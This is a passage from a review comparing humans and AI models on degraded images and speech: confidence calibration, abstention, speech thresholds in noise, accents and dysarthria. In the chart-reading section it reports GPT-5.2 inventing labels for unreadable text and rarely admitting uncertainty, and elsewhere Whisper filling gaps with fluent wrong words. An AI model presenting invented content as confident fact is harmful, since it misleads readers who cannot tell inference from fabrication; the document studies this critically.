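Here T is the number of tokens and yₜ is the token at position t. To test whether either kind of confidence could detect errors, Ferdous calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives some of the July 2026 results for Qwen2-VL-2B.

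| Condition | Accuracy | Error detection, stated confidence | Error detection, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe resampling | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model's stated confidence was nearly useless. Its average stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, including severe low light, where the model did no better than guessing. Internal confidence detected errors well in the first four conditions. Each of those results rests on only 7 to 13 mistakes, and some of the paper's other high scores rest on even fewer. On clear photographs, the model made only one mistake, so the internal confidence score of 0.92 depends on where that answer ranked.

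SmolVLM's internal confidence was a weaker guide, and in several conditions its score could have been due to chance. The model almost never stated a confidence. In the pilot tests, only one of five attempts with the best prompt produced a usable number.

Both signals failed in severe low light, which Ferdous simulated by cutting the brightness to 15% and adding noise. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell by 77 percentage points, but its average internal confidence fell by less than 6. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its internal confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before a picture reaches the model. A simple brightness check could catch these photographs, most of which would pass a confidence threshold.

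Users of commercial models may not have access to internal probabilities, but they can ask for a second reading. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, found that this helps only if the second view is different. Gemini 3.8 Flash read each of 96 large grid diagrams twice, and close-up crops settled any disagreement between the two readings. It transcribed 57 grids perfectly when both readings used the same upright image, and 86 when the second used a rotated copy. The model tended to repeat its mistakes when it saw the same view again, so agreement between its readings was not a sign that they were correct. These diagrams were dense but clear, and rotating a photograph that is too dark may not help.

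### The option to say "I cannot tell"

Many tests force a model to choose an answer, which makes it look more confident than it might be in conversation. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added an "unknown" option to yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contained an object, but the models still rarely chose it when the picture was degraded. When they had to list the objects instead, they listed somewhat fewer real objects and somewhat more that weren't there. Their answers became drastically worse only when the image was removed.

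A vision-language model may keep giving the same answer as a picture gets blurrier because it isn't using the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracks whether answers change as blur increases, and includes a question that one Qwen model answered correctly at every level of blur. When a picture is unreadable, a correct answer may come from the wording of the question or from general knowledge, so accuracy on blurred pictures can overstate how much visual information a model extracts from them.

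The wording of the abstention option also matters. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small models on questions about scenes in fog and murky water. When the option was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", four models chose it on 85% to 97% of questions in fog with 7.8 metres of visibility. When it was "I don't know", one of the four chose it on only 53%, down from 85%. The fifth model chose the longer option on 96% of questions about clear images, so its abstentions were not a useful warning. A low abstention rate may therefore reflect the wording of the test, and a high one is informative only if the model answers when the image is clear.

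### Recoverable and lost information

Sometimes the best response to a blurred picture is to infer what is missing rather than decline to answer. If the labels on a chart's axis run 10, 20, a blur, 40, a reader can work out that the missing label is 30, but a blurred category name may be impossible to recover. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in a test of eight models on bar charts, line plots and pie charts from scientific papers. Human annotators confirmed which blurred items a reader could infer from the rest of the figure and which were lost.

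When asked directly about lost items, Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71% of cases. No other model exceeded 19%, and GPT-5.2 did so in only 8%. GPT-5.2 gave an invented answer in 96% of cases, so it must sometimes have admitted uncertainty and still invented an answer. In one chart, it replaced the blurred label "Academic Funding" with "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure. Whisper similarly tends to fill gaps in noisy speech with fluent but wrong words, which are equally hard for a reader to spot.

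GPT-5.2's descriptions of the clear figures scored 91.6 out of 100, slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.2, so a general weakness at reading figures does not explain why it invented labels. The form of the request made some difference. When GPT-5.2 described a whole figure instead of answering a question about the blurred part, it mentioned the problem in 23% of cases. Oamen and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful encourages them to give a definite answer to a direct question.

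Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 could both use context when it was available. Their answers about recoverable items were right 66% and 59% of the time, respectively. On lost items, the eight models' answers were right only 5% to 14% of the time. Readers cannot tell a sound inference from an invention unless the model also explains that the label was unreadable and how it filled the gap.

These August 2026 results do not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly separates readable labels from unreadable ones. A model that called every blurred label unreadable would get a perfect score on the lost items, and the score for recoverable items excludes the times a model declined to answer. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the responses. People prepared the figures and checked some of the grading, but nobody measured how often human readers would say they could not read the same labels.

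## Listening tests in noise and reverberation

Hearing clinics test how well people follow speech in noise, and some researchers have given the same tests to speech recognisers. A clinical test usually fixes the accuracy and finds the noise level that produces it, whereas most of the experiments on images fixed the distortion and measured accuracy. The result of the clinical test is the speech reception threshold (SRT), the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener gets half the words right. A lower threshold is better, because the listener can cope with more noise.

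### How to find a threshold

In an adaptive test, the tester plays a sentence and counts the words that the listener repeats correctly. If more than half are right, the tester plays the next sentence at a lower SNR, and if fewer are, at a higher one. After about two dozen sentences, the SNR settles around the threshold.

QuickSIN (Quick Speech-in-Noise) uses fixed steps instead. *Musical Experience and the Aging Auditory System* describes the procedure. The listener hears six sentences while four other people talk in the background. The SNR starts at 25 dB and drops by 5 dB with each sentence, down to 0 dB. Each sentence has five keywords. In "The square peg will settle in the round hole," they are "square", "peg", "settle", "round" and "hole".

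The table shows invented results for a listener and a recogniser.

| Keywords right at each SNR | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Recogniser | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

The listener gets 80% of the keywords at 5 dB and 20% at 0 dB, so the threshold is halfway between, at 2.5 dB. By the same reasoning, the recogniser's threshold is 7.5 dB. There is also a shortcut. Each 5 dB step has five keywords, so each keyword is worth 1 dB, and with K for the total number right,

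SRT = 27.5 − K

Clinicians usually report the SNR loss, which *Cortical-brainstem interplay during speech perception in older adults* defines as the distance from the normal-hearing average of 2 dB. The loss is then 25.5 − K, which gives 0.5 dB for the listener and 5.5 dB for the recogniser. Audiologists usually treat a loss of up to 3 dB as normal or nearly so, 3 to 7 dB as mild, 7 to 15 dB as moderate and more than 15 dB as severe, so the invented recogniser has a mild loss. One lucky guess lowers the loss by 1 dB, so testers often average the results from several lists of sentences.

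Thresholds from different tests are not comparable. *Thoughts on the potential to compensate a hearing loss in noise* (2021) reports that people with normal hearing have a threshold of −7 dB in steady noise and −19 dB in noise that rises and falls, both on the German matrix sentence test. The 12 dB difference arises because people catch pieces of speech when the noise dips. A fair comparison therefore requires testing people and machines on the same sentences in the same noise.

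### Why these tests suit machines

The sentences in a matrix test all follow one pattern. *Prediction of speech intelligibility with DNN-based performance measures* (2022) describes the German version, in which each sentence has a name, a verb, a number, an adjective and an object. An English equivalent would be "Peter sells five green chairs." Each word can be combined with any choice of the others, so the words already heard give no clue to the next one. *Evaluating Speech Enhancement Systems Through Listening Effort* (2024) points out that testers can use the material repeatedly with one listener, because the listener cannot answer from memory.

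Unpredictable words are also useful for testing machines. *Interactive spatial speech recognition maps based on simulated speech recognition experiments* (2021) explains that the fixed pattern makes it easy to give a recogniser ideal knowledge of the grammar. The result then depends mostly on how well the recogniser identifies sounds. Practised listeners also know the pattern and the short list of words for each position, but a general-purpose recogniser such as Whisper does not and has to choose from its whole vocabulary. Some of the difference between their thresholds may come from this knowledge rather than from hearing.

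A threshold can also distinguish two recognisers that score alike at one noise level because both get nearly every word right, or nearly every word wrong. The human norms also make a threshold easier to interpret than a word error rate.

Thresholds give little information about the kinds of mistakes a listener makes. QuickSIN counts only keywords, so a recogniser is not penalised for adding a few invented words. Researchers also cannot easily calculate error consistency (κ) from two observers' thresholds, because κ compares responses to the same recordings. Both observers are right half the time at threshold, which would make κ easy to interpret, but they reach it at different noise levels and so hear different recordings.

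### Normal hearing or mild impairment

In 2024, Slaney and Fitzgerald used QuickSIN to test recognisers trained on millions of hours of speech. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* reports that the recognisers ranged from normal to mildly impaired relative to human listeners. On the usual scale, a mild impairment means a loss of no more than 7 dB.

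"Impaired" describes the recogniser's score and does not imply that it hears as a person with hearing loss does. Even among people, the score is only loosely related to hearing loss. In *Cortical-brainstem interplay during speech perception in older adults*, people with normal hearing had an average SNR loss of 1.1 dB and people with hearing loss averaged 2 dB, a difference that chance could explain. Scores varied far more in the group with hearing loss, from −2.5 to 8.5 dB.

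Hoffner and colleagues tested several sizes of Whisper in English and German, using sentences from tests that diagnose hearing loss. On unpredictable US English sentences without echo, the largest model performed like a listener with mild hearing loss. In German, its threshold was 4.9 dB worse, so it could tolerate only about a third as much noise power. The most likely reason is that Whisper was trained mainly on English recordings.

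The same paper extrapolates from the difference between the two languages to estimate that this model can do better than people with normal hearing on US English without echo. This seems to contradict the finding of mild impairment, but that finding was measured rather than extrapolated. If Whisper's threshold on some German sentences were 3 dB worse than people's, for example, subtracting the 4.9 dB penalty for German would put it 1.9 dB ahead in English. This reasoning works only if the penalty is the same for other sentences and conditions.

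Both statements could be true if they apply to different material. The measurement used unpredictable sentences, which prevent Whisper from using its knowledge of how words go together. With more natural sentences, this knowledge might put it ahead. But for unpredictable English sentences, the measured impairment is better evidence than the estimated advantage.

### Rooms with an echo

Hoffner and colleagues also compared people and Whisper on German speech in simulated or recorded rooms with reverberation and noise from a particular direction. People's thresholds were at least 5.9 dB better, so they could tolerate about four times as much noise power. If the 4.9 dB penalty for German were the same in these rooms, the gap in English could be as small as 1 dB. Much of the difference may come from the language rather than the reverberation.

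Having two ears helps listeners separate a voice from noise that comes from another direction. Whisper works from a single audio channel, so it cannot use the direction of a sound in this way. A recogniser with several microphones might do better in the same room.

*RIR-Mega-Speech* (Goswami, 2026) measured the effect of echo without added noise by combining audiobook recordings with simulated room responses. A room response describes how a room would echo a single click, and combining it with a clean recording makes the speaker sound as if they were in that room. On 1,500 recordings, Whisper small had a word error rate of 5.2% without echo and 7.7% with it. The error rate was about 6% in rooms where sound took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to fade by 60 dB, and about 10% where it took 1.0 to 1.2 seconds.

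These are modest increases. When Goswami added white noise at an SNR of 10 to 15 dB to 500 of the echoing recordings, the error rate rose to 31%. Goswami did not test noise alone, so it is unclear whether noise and echo together raise the error rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Goswami also listened to eight of the recordings with the most errors and found that Whisper had confused similar consonants, writing "bad" for "bat", and had dropped unstressed words such as "the" and "to". People might well make these mistakes too, but the study did not test human listeners.

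### Pub noise and face masks

Patman and Chodroff compared their British listeners with wav2vec 2.0 and two sizes of Whisper, base and large. They presented the sentences in either pub noise or speech-shaped noise, a steady hiss with the same balance of frequencies as speech, at several signal-to-noise ratios. The speakers recorded the sentences both with and without a cotton face mask.

People did better than wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper base. Whisper large-v3 beat people in every condition except pub noise, where the two were about equal. The University of Zurich reports that Chodroff found this impressive because the sentences had no surrounding context and each word was hard to predict from the ones before it. Aldholmi cites a similar result for second-language English, where only Whisper large matched or beat listeners, and only in milder noise.

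Whisper large-v3 may have lost its advantage in pub noise because the noise rises and falls. The German matrix test shows how much people gain from dips in the noise, and a recogniser may gain less. Pub noise also includes other voices, which a recogniser could mistake for the target speech. Patman and Chodroff's comparison cannot separate these explanations.

Face masks mainly weaken sounds above 1 kHz, according to *Effects of face masks on speech recognition in multi-talker babble noise*. Much of the information that distinguishes consonants such as "s" and "f" lies in this range. A cotton mask removes far less than the filters that made Lippmann and Carlson's recognisers fail in the 1990s, and Whisper large-v3 still outperformed people on speech through a cotton mask.

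The models were trained on very different amounts of speech. Meta trained wav2vec 2.0 on 960 hours of English, or 40 days of continuous sound. The default version of Whisper was trained on more than 75 years of speech, and the version that beat people was trained on more than 500 years. Someone who heard speech for 16 hours a day until age 20 would have heard about 13 years of it. Chodroff notes that people reach this level of skill in a few years.

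The comparison is not entirely fair to Whisper, which learns from recordings alone, while children can also see who is talking and what about, and can ask questions. Whisper also had to learn many languages besides English, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Training on this scale also makes it hard to know whether Whisper has a general ability to recognize speech in noise or has only learned from many noisy recordings. The same problem arises with image models trained on blurred photographs.

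### How decoders shape the errors

In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 produced gibberish, while Whisper filled the gaps with fluent but wrong text. The design of the two recognisers may explain this difference. Each has an encoder, which turns sound into a series of numerical descriptions, and a decoder, which turns those descriptions into text. The main decoder designs differ in how much each new piece of text depends on the text before it.

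**Connectionist temporal classification (CTC).** This is the method behind wav2vec 2.0. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) describes a version that maps short frames of sound directly to letter probabilities, with no language model. One of the options for each frame is a blank, which means that no new letter begins there. A program then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, so the frames c, c, blank, a, a, t become "cat". With π for one sequence of frame labels and T for the number of frames,

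P(π | audio) = p(π₁ | audio) × p(π₂ | audio) × … × p(π_T | audio)

CTC computes the probability of a transcript by summing the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to it. Each sequence's probability is a product of factors, none of which depends on the other letters chosen. When noise blurs the last sound of "nine", nothing in this calculation prevents the output "nime", which is close to the sound but isn't a word. But the encoder takes in the surrounding sound and can learn common letter patterns from it, so CTC output is usually well spelled when the recording is clear. As noise increases, this context becomes less reliable and misspellings become more common.

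A transducer extends a CTC system with a network that takes the text output so far as input, so it can learn that "nime" is an unlikely word. At each frame, it either outputs another piece of text or moves on to the next frame, so it must still go through the recording in order and stop when the recording ends. Its errors should be more readable than a CTC system's and closer to the sound than Whisper's, with gaps wherever it moves on without outputting text. Patman and Chodroff did not test a transducer, so their results cannot confirm this.

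**Attention decoders.** Whisper predicts each piece of text from all the text so far and from whichever parts of the recording the decoder gives most weight to. If y₁ to yₙ are the pieces of text,

P(text | audio) = p(y₁ | audio) × p(y₂ | y₁, audio) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, audio)

The decoder relies mostly on the sound when speech is clear, and more on the preceding words when the sound is weak. After "half past", it strongly favours a number, and "five" shares a vowel with "nine", so it may write "five" when the speaker said "nine". The wrong word then becomes part of the context for the next word. In the invented hospital sentence, "notes" follows "removed the warning" much more naturally than "dose" does, so the early mistakes make the later one more likely.

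An attention decoder also has no fixed link between a word and a moment in the recording, so it can skip a passage or repeat a phrase. It can also continue after the speech has ended, because it stops only when it predicts that the text is complete. This allows the long repetitions that de Oliveira and colleagues found and some of the hallucinations that users encounter.

Newer recognisers feed the encoded sound into a large language model already trained on written text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* lists Qwen3-ASR, Canary-Qwen and Granite-Speech as examples. Their greater knowledge of text should help them recover words that noise has partly hidden, but it should also make their wrong guesses more fluent and so harder for a reader to notice.

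*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) introduces a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages and compares two versions with seven billion parameters each, a CTC model and one that uses a language-model decoder. It reports character error rate, which is calculated like word error rate but on single characters. On the noisiest recordings, the language-model version had an error rate of 10% or less in every group of languages. The CTC version stayed below 15% for languages with medium or large amounts of training data. Text context thus seems to reduce errors in noise, although the character error rate does not show whether the remaining errors are close to the correct words or invented.

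The decoder explanation fits Patman and Chodroff's results, but their experiment does not prove it, because wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper also differ in the amount and variety of their training data. A stricter test would attach different decoders to the same encoder, train them on the same recordings and compare their mistakes in noise. Whisper base and Whisper large have the same type of decoder, yet only the large model outperformed people, so the decoder better explains the form of the errors than their number.

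Listeners use context too, but they can leave a gap when they can't make out a word. In tests by de Oliveira and colleagues, which included noisy speech that software had cleaned up, people could mark speech as incomprehensible. Most recognisers have no standard way to show in a transcript that a word was spoken but could not be made out. Developers could add one if the recogniser's confidence scores are a good enough guide to when to use it.

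### Arabic sentences in aircraft noise

Aldholmi's 2026 experiment shows that the human tendency to leave words out occurs in more than one language and also in people with hearing loss. It tested 20 sighted listeners, ten blind listeners and ten people with hearing loss, who listened without their hearing aids. Half of the 40 sentences were commands and half were questions, and listeners could replay each one as often as they liked before repeating it aloud. Aldholmi gave the same recordings to Whisper and TurboScribe, a commercial transcription service.

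| Observer | Error at +10 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB | Deletions | Substitutions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind listeners | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| Sighted listeners | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Listeners with hearing loss | 20% | 35% | 55% | 75% | 38% | 25% | 21% |
| Whisper | 6% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 7% | 18% | 19% |
| TurboScribe | 8% | 18% | 35% | 50% | 8% | 16% | 17% |

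All three groups of people deleted more words than they substituted or inserted, although their accuracy differed greatly. Both recognisers did the reverse. The recognisers' overall accuracy was closest to that of the sighted listeners, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in error types.

Between the mildest and the heaviest noise, the error rate rose by 35 percentage points for sighted listeners, 39 for Whisper, 42 for TurboScribe and 55 for people with hearing loss. The recognisers' decline in heavy noise was closer to that of the sighted listeners, although Aldholmi compares it to that of people with hearing loss.

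Listeners and recognisers also differed in which words they deleted. About three quarters of the small grammatical words that sighted listeners omitted were quantifiers, such as "all", or conjunctions, such as "and". Aldholmi suggests that people drop words that are easy to reconstruct from context. The recognisers' deletions were spread evenly over five classes of words, but with only three to six deletions in each class, this even spread could easily be due to chance.

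People understood questions better than commands, while the recognisers showed no significant difference. Aldholmi attributes people's advantage on questions to rising pitch, which the recognisers may not use. But the questions and commands contained different words, so pitch may not be the cause. The lack of a significant difference for the recognisers is also weak evidence, because the study tested only two.

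The results also call for caution because the groups are small, the blind listeners were all men, and no hearing test confirmed the type or severity of participants' self-reported hearing loss. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Half the sentences were commands and half were questions, so the overall error rate should lie between the rates for the two types. But at −10 dB, blind listeners have an error rate of 11% on commands, 4% on questions and 15% overall, which is the sum of the two rates rather than their average. The same happens in nearly every other condition. The error types do not match the totals either, so only the broad contrast between people and recognisers is reliable.

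Recognisers do not always avoid deletions. *Evaluation of recognition errors of hybrid and transformer-based ASR systems* (Ranzenberger, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined German video lectures in which recognisers had dropped whole blocks of words. Whisper did best, and its output preserved the meaning in 90% of the error segments that people annotated. So many of these errors may have left the meaning intact because lectures contain hesitations and repetitions that a transcript can omit without harm. Short scripted sentences contain fewer dispensable words, so results from noise tests may not predict how often a recogniser will drop words from natural speech.

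### Newer models and overlapping voices

Several comparisons with systems newer than Whisper large-v3 use tasks other than transcription. In *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks* (Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy, 2025), 40 people listened to stories of about three minutes and answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Half the listeners were native speakers of Hindi and half of Kannada, and all also heard stories in Indian English, their second language.

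Some recordings had a man and a woman telling different stories at equal loudness. The researchers asked listeners to follow one speaker, then tested them on both stories. Audio-language models, which accept sound as well as text, received the same recordings and instructions. The table shows the results for people and two of the models.

| Observer and language | One voice alone | Two voices: story to follow | Two voices: story to ignore |
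|---|---|---|---|
| People, English | 81.3% | 72.5% | 60.4% |
| People, Hindi | 95.0% | 91.0% | 59.0% |
| People, Kannada | 96.7% | 80.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 90.8% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hindi | 100.0% | 97.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kannada | 99.0% | 88.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o Audio, English | 95.3% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o Audio, Hindi | 96.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
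| GPT-4o Audio, Kannada | 95.5% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than people in every condition. GPT-4o Audio was more accurate than people in English, but less accurate on the story they were told to follow in Hindi and Kannada, the listeners' native languages. People missed many more questions about the story they were told to ignore than about the one they were told to follow, particularly in their native language, while GPT-4o Audio did almost equally well on both. Kankanala and colleagues conclude that the models process both voices at once even when told to attend to one.

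The test measures memory as well as hearing. People had to remember two stories long enough to answer 20 questions, while the models could refer back to the whole recording. Multiple-choice answers also don't show whether a model would keep the two voices apart in a transcript, because a model that mixed sentences from both stories might still pick the right options.

*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports the opposite result for transcription. People got 80% of keywords right when speech and noise were equally loud, whereas a large recogniser got more than 80% of words wrong in heavy noise. When voices overlapped, the recogniser often combined pieces of both speakers' speech. This is weak evidence of a general human advantage, because there were only nine volunteers and some of the human figures came from earlier studies. An ordinary recogniser also cannot be told which voice to follow, unlike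 the models tested by Kankanala and colleagues.

People do better when the task is to judge the sound itself. *MRMAD* (2026) tested whether audio-language models could tell how speech, music and other sounds had been degraded. Three audio experts scored about 99% on each of its three tasks, and three non-experts scored 81%, 94% and 88%. All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro did substantially worse than people. In *DistortBench*, the similar test for images, the best model about matched the human annotators. Six listeners are too few to establish exactly how well people do on *MRMAD*, but they were trained on an example of each degradation, so the task was clear to them.

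Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIL*, tested 26 audio-language models on a wider range of abilities and recruited 24 people for comparison. Six models beat people overall, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place, but every model did worse than people on auditory processing. This category includes distorted speech, along with rhythm, music and the direction of sounds. The models averaged 44% on auditory processing and 56% on questions that required general knowledge. Jin and colleagues suggest that much of the models' success comes from what they learned from text. Only two to five people answered each question, and the category combines seven abilities, so the result does not show how far the best models trail people on distorted speech alone.

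## Accented and impaired speech

Most of the listening tests described so far paired clear talkers with poor listening conditions. With accented or impaired speech, the difficulty comes from the talker. Noise can mask a consonant completely, and practice cannot bring it back. An accent leaves the signal intact and usually differs from familiar pronunciation in regular ways. Someone who says "vest" for "west" will probably also say "vater" for "water", so a listener who notices the first can work out the second.

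Impaired speech is less regular than accented speech. In dysarthria, damage to the nervous system disrupts control of the muscles used for speaking. A speaker may blur together sounds that other people keep apart, and may say the same word differently each time. A listener can still learn a lot about such a voice, but some distinctions between sounds may be missing from the recording altogether.

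### Getting used to a talker

People can adapt to an unfamiliar talker within minutes. In *Generalized perceptual adaptation to second-language speech*, 195 American listeners practised on 60 simple sentences, about two or three minutes of speech. The talkers' first languages were Brazilian Portuguese, Spanish, Farsi and Turkish. In a later test, practice sometimes helped listeners understand a different talker with a different accent. Practice with the same talker was not consistently more useful than practice with someone else, so some of what listeners learn seems to apply beyond a single talker.

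Listeners also get used to the noise. *Talker-specific perceptual adaptation to second-language speech-in-noise* reports four experiments, each with ten second-language talkers and 100 listeners. People understood a talker better in loud noise if they had first heard that talker in quiet and then in gradually increasing noise. To separate the possible causes, two further experiments gave listeners experience of the talker only in quiet or only in loud noise, and found that both kinds of experience contributed.

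Unlike a human listener, an ordinary recogniser does not learn from hearing a talker. Whisper can use the earlier part of a recording to interpret the rest, but it keeps nothing for the next one. To adapt it to a talker, somebody has to collect that person's speech, pair it with correct transcripts and train the model further. People may therefore improve over a long test with one talker while the recogniser stays the same.

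### Second-language English in noise

*Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, 2024) tested four recognisers on second-language English mixed with noise. Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially at low signal-to-noise ratios.

Some of this divergence follows from the number of errors. If Whisper and a listener each get 90% of the words right, they must write the same word at least 80% of the time. If each gets only 40% right, they may share no words at all. To find out whether Whisper makes different errors from people, researchers need to look at the words both got wrong, and compare how often Whisper and a listener write the same wrong word with how often two listeners do. A real difference would not be surprising, since Patman and Chodroff saw Whisper fill gaps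 with fluent text where their listeners left fragments.

*Large-scale assessment of speech intelligibility* (Kim, Goldrick and Bradlow) describes a database that would allow such a check, because it includes the listeners' raw transcripts. It covers 114 second-language talkers and 25 native talkers, each with 120 sentences and ten listeners. Average accuracy ranged from 43.7% to 92.7% for the second-language talkers and from 69.9% to 94.8% for the native talkers. Many second-language talkers must therefore have been easier to understand than the least clear native talker, so a result for "accented speech" depends heavily on which talkers were recorded.

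The order of the sentences complicates comparisons with machines. To get the widest possible range of scores, the researchers started listeners at −4 dB and finished without noise, so listeners had the most practice with the talker by the time they reached the easiest block. A recogniser can improve across the blocks only because the noise falls. If people improve more than the recogniser does, it may be because they adapted to the talker.

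Recognisers and people may agree on which sounds are unusual but disagree on what they heard instead. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation* (2023) compares a recogniser's output on second-language English with human annotators' judgements, sound by sound. The recogniser's errors broadly matched the sounds that annotators judged to depart from the expected pronunciation, but the recogniser and the annotators often differed on which sound had replaced the expected one. The annotators were judging pronunciation, which is a different task from understanding a sentence.

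### How much a sentence helps

*Accented sentence and word recognition* (Chen, Kwong and Creel, 2024) compared Whisper with 75 human transcribers on 300 English sentences. Ten of the 20 speakers had US accents and ten had Mexican Spanish accents. Each sentence ended in one of 100 target words. The last word was easy to predict in a third of the sentences ("The farmer milked the cows") and hard to predict in another third ("The farmer milked the nose"). In the remaining third, it was hard to predict and the sentence also contained a made-up word ("The marmer milked the nose").

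Larger versions of Whisper made fewer errors, but all versions did worse on the Spanish-accented speakers. Commercial speech recognisers are known to make more errors for some social groups than for others, but *Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* reports an experiment in which accent affected human listeners roughly as much as it affected Whisper.

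People and Whisper also both did better on predictable sentences, which suggests they use context in the same way. To test this, Chen and colleagues cut the last word out of each recording and presented it alone. The word sounded the same, so any change in the error rate had to come from removing the rest of the sentence. The invented figures below show why this matters.

| Errors on the last word (invented) | Word alone | Unpredictable sentence | Predictable sentence |
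|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Whisper | 35% | 20% | 8% |

People and Whisper would look identical if the test had only the two sentence conditions. Comparison with isolated words shows that Whisper gained 15 points from a sentence that gave no useful hint about the word, while people gained nothing. In the real results, too, people benefited only from predictable sentences, while Whisper benefited from any sentence.

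Chen and colleagues suggest that Whisper may have been trained on few very short recordings, or may need a longer stretch of sound than people do. Whisper processes sound in 30-second windows, so the window for a half-second word is mostly silence. If short recordings are the problem, part of Whisper's apparent gain from context reflects its poor performance on isolated words. Researchers could test this by placing each target word after unrelated words from the same speaker, which would lengthen the recording without adding sentence context.

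It is also unclear why people showed no gain. Hearing a few words in the speaker's voice may have helped, while expecting "cows" made "nose" harder to accept, and the two effects could have cancelled out. On isolated words, people had a lower error rate than the best Whisper model, though the difference may not be reliable, and they made different kinds of mistakes. Lippmann's 1997 review described a similar contrast, in which listeners did well on sound alone while a recogniser depended on information about which words tend to follow which.

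*Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers with native Dutch listeners on the speech of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. Here too, the recognisers did about as well as the listeners, and sometimes better. The researchers also ran the recognisers on the full collections from which they had drawn the test recordings, and found that the choice of recordings affected the conclusions. Any such comparison has this problem, because a recogniser can transcribe a whole collection but listeners usually have time for only a small part.

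### Mild and severe impairment

In *Dysarthric Speech Intelligibility Evaluation*, Dam, Berta and colleagues (2026) asked 25 listeners to rate how intelligible 20 Hungarian speakers were, 15 of whom had dysarthria. Nineteen of the listeners had trained in speech and language therapy. The table compares the listeners' ratings with the average score of four recognisers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Speakers | Recognisers | Trained listeners | Untrained listeners |
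|---|---|---|---|
| No dysarthria (5) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mild (7) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Moderate (5) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Severe (3) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Mild dysarthria affected the recognisers' scores much more than it affected the ratings. The recognisers' apparent advantage on severe dysarthria is less convincing. A rating is an overall impression, while the recognisers' scores seem to come from counting wrong characters, which gives credit for a few correct letters in an otherwise useless transcript. Also, only three speakers had severe dysarthria.

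Severely dysarthric speech can be very hard for both people and machines to transcribe. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested listeners and three off-the-shelf recognisers on the speech of one Dutch speaker. All had word error rates above 70% on average. After further training on this speaker's recordings, the recognisers did better than the listeners, though their error rates were still above 23%. It is fairer to compare a recogniser trained on one person's speech with a listener who knows that person well than with a stranger.

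### Strangers, assistants and a personal recogniser

*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine errors on the speech of a Czech teenager with severe dysarthria after a spinal injury and a permanent opening in the windpipe. The standard version of Whisper large-v3 got no words right. The researchers trained a much smaller Whisper model on ordinary Czech, Czech recordings altered to resemble the teenager's speech, and about 27 hours of the teenager's own speech.

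Reading aloud had bored and discouraged the teenager, so most of this speech came from scripted conversations about their interests. A synthetic voice played the other character and left pauses for the teenager's replies. For the comparison with people, the researchers took 25 recordings of one to three words each from conversations they had kept out of the training data.

| Observer | Character error rate |
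|---|---|
| Eight strangers, average | 1.182 |
| Four of the speaker's assistants, average | 0.708 |
| Personalised recogniser | 0.565 |
| Best assistant | 0.423 |

A blank transcript would score 1 on this measure, because every character would count as a deletion. The strangers therefore did worse, on average, than if they had written nothing. The recogniser scored better than three of the four assistants, and those three averaged about 0.80.

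The assistant who scored best was one of the researchers and had prepared the dataset. They knew what the teenager was likely to say and were used to listening without seeing the teenager's face. The other assistants normally rely on lip-reading, gestures and the chance to check what they have heard. The test allowed none of these, so their scores probably understate how well they understand the teenager in everyday life.

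The recogniser had also trained on similar conversations, and its software favoured words from a Czech dictionary and from the training sessions. Without this word list, its error rate on a larger set of scripted conversations rose from 0.433 to 0.572. Both the best assistant and the recogniser therefore had prior exposure to the voice, the likely topics and the sound-only format.

The recogniser needed training on the teenager's own speech to improve. After training on other people's ordinary and altered Czech, its average error rate over three kinds of conversation rose from 1.118 to 2.404, because it inserted a lot of invented text. Training on the teenager's own recordings lowered the rate to 0.657, and recordings made through the phone app lowered it to 0.506.

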